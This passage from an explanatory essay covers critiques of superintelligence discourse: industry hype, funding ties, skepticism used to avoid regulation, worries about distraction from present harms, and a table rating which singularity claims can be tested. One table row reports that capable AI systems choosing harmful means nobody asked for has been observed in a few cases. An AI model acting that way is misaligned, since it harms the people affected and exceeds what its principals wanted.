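Some critics focus more on the effects of talk about superintelligence than on whether it is possible. Grba argues that the AI industry has built a culture of overpromising, and that institutes with close ties to companies help spread speculation about extreme risks. He adds that researchers who study threats to human survival tend to favor AI over dangers that are much better documented. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker makes the related argument that technology billionaires' plans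 for superintelligence and space colonies are science fiction based on bad science.

Money links the AI industry to those who worry about superintelligence. Brundage mentions that Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. Warnings can also work as advertising, since a company that says its product may become dangerously powerful implies that it is already powerful.

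None of this bears on whether superintelligence is possible. A drug may work even if its maker profits when doctors believe in it.

An AI company can gain from excitement about superintelligence when seeking investors and from doubt about it when talking to regulators. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Baum warned that companies might encourage doubt to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did about the link between smoking and cancer. He believed that most scepticism so far had been honest, but thought such a campaign would probably succeed because the subject is so uncertain.

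Critics also complain that the story distracts people from present harms. In a 2015 essay for Edge.org, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the singularity has the marks of an urban legend, with some scientific plausibility and a deliciously frightening ending. He was more worried that people would hand important decisions to machines that don't understand what they are doing. Nordmann and Floridi agree that imagined problems take attention from real ones.

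In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI as a threat to human survival distract people from its immediate harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, they showed some participants headlines about the threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in general remained more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments measured what people think after reading headlines, so they don't rule out distraction in how legislators spend their time or foundations spend their money.

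The two worries also overlap more than Dennett's essay suggests. A hospital that lets an incompetent program choose treatments and a laboratory that can't control a brilliant one have both given a machine more authority than they can supervise. Rules requiring that systems be tested and that a person be able to stop them would help with both.

### What can be tested now

Some parts of the singularity claim are no longer imaginary, but others are as speculative as they were when critics first called it fiction.

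| Part of the claim | How to test it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can surpass people at difficult intellectual work | Set problems with answers that others can check | True for some kinds of work, including much of mathematics |
| One system can do the full range of human intellectual work | Give it many different jobs for months, with little supervision | Testable, but nobody has shown it |
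| A computer will pass a long Turing test by 2029 | Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | Open |
| AI can speed up its own development without more human effort | Hold staff and computing constant and measure progress | Testable, but without clear evidence of a self-sustaining loop |
| Capable systems may choose harmful means that nobody asked for | Controlled experiments and reports of accidents | Observed in a few cases |
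| Self-improvement would continue far beyond the human level | Only early trends, until it happens | An extrapolation |
| What a superintelligence would want, and what life would be like afterwards | No known test | Imagination |

The last two rows are different kinds of speculation. Researchers can look for early signs of a runaway and say beforehand how large an effect would impress them. Nobody has a comparable method for finding out what a mind far beyond the human level would do with its abilities. Experiments on today's systems give some hints, but those systems don't have such abilities. Campbell told Vinge that nobody could write a story about such a mind, and writers who describe its plans in detail are attempting to do so, whether they promise immortality or extinction.
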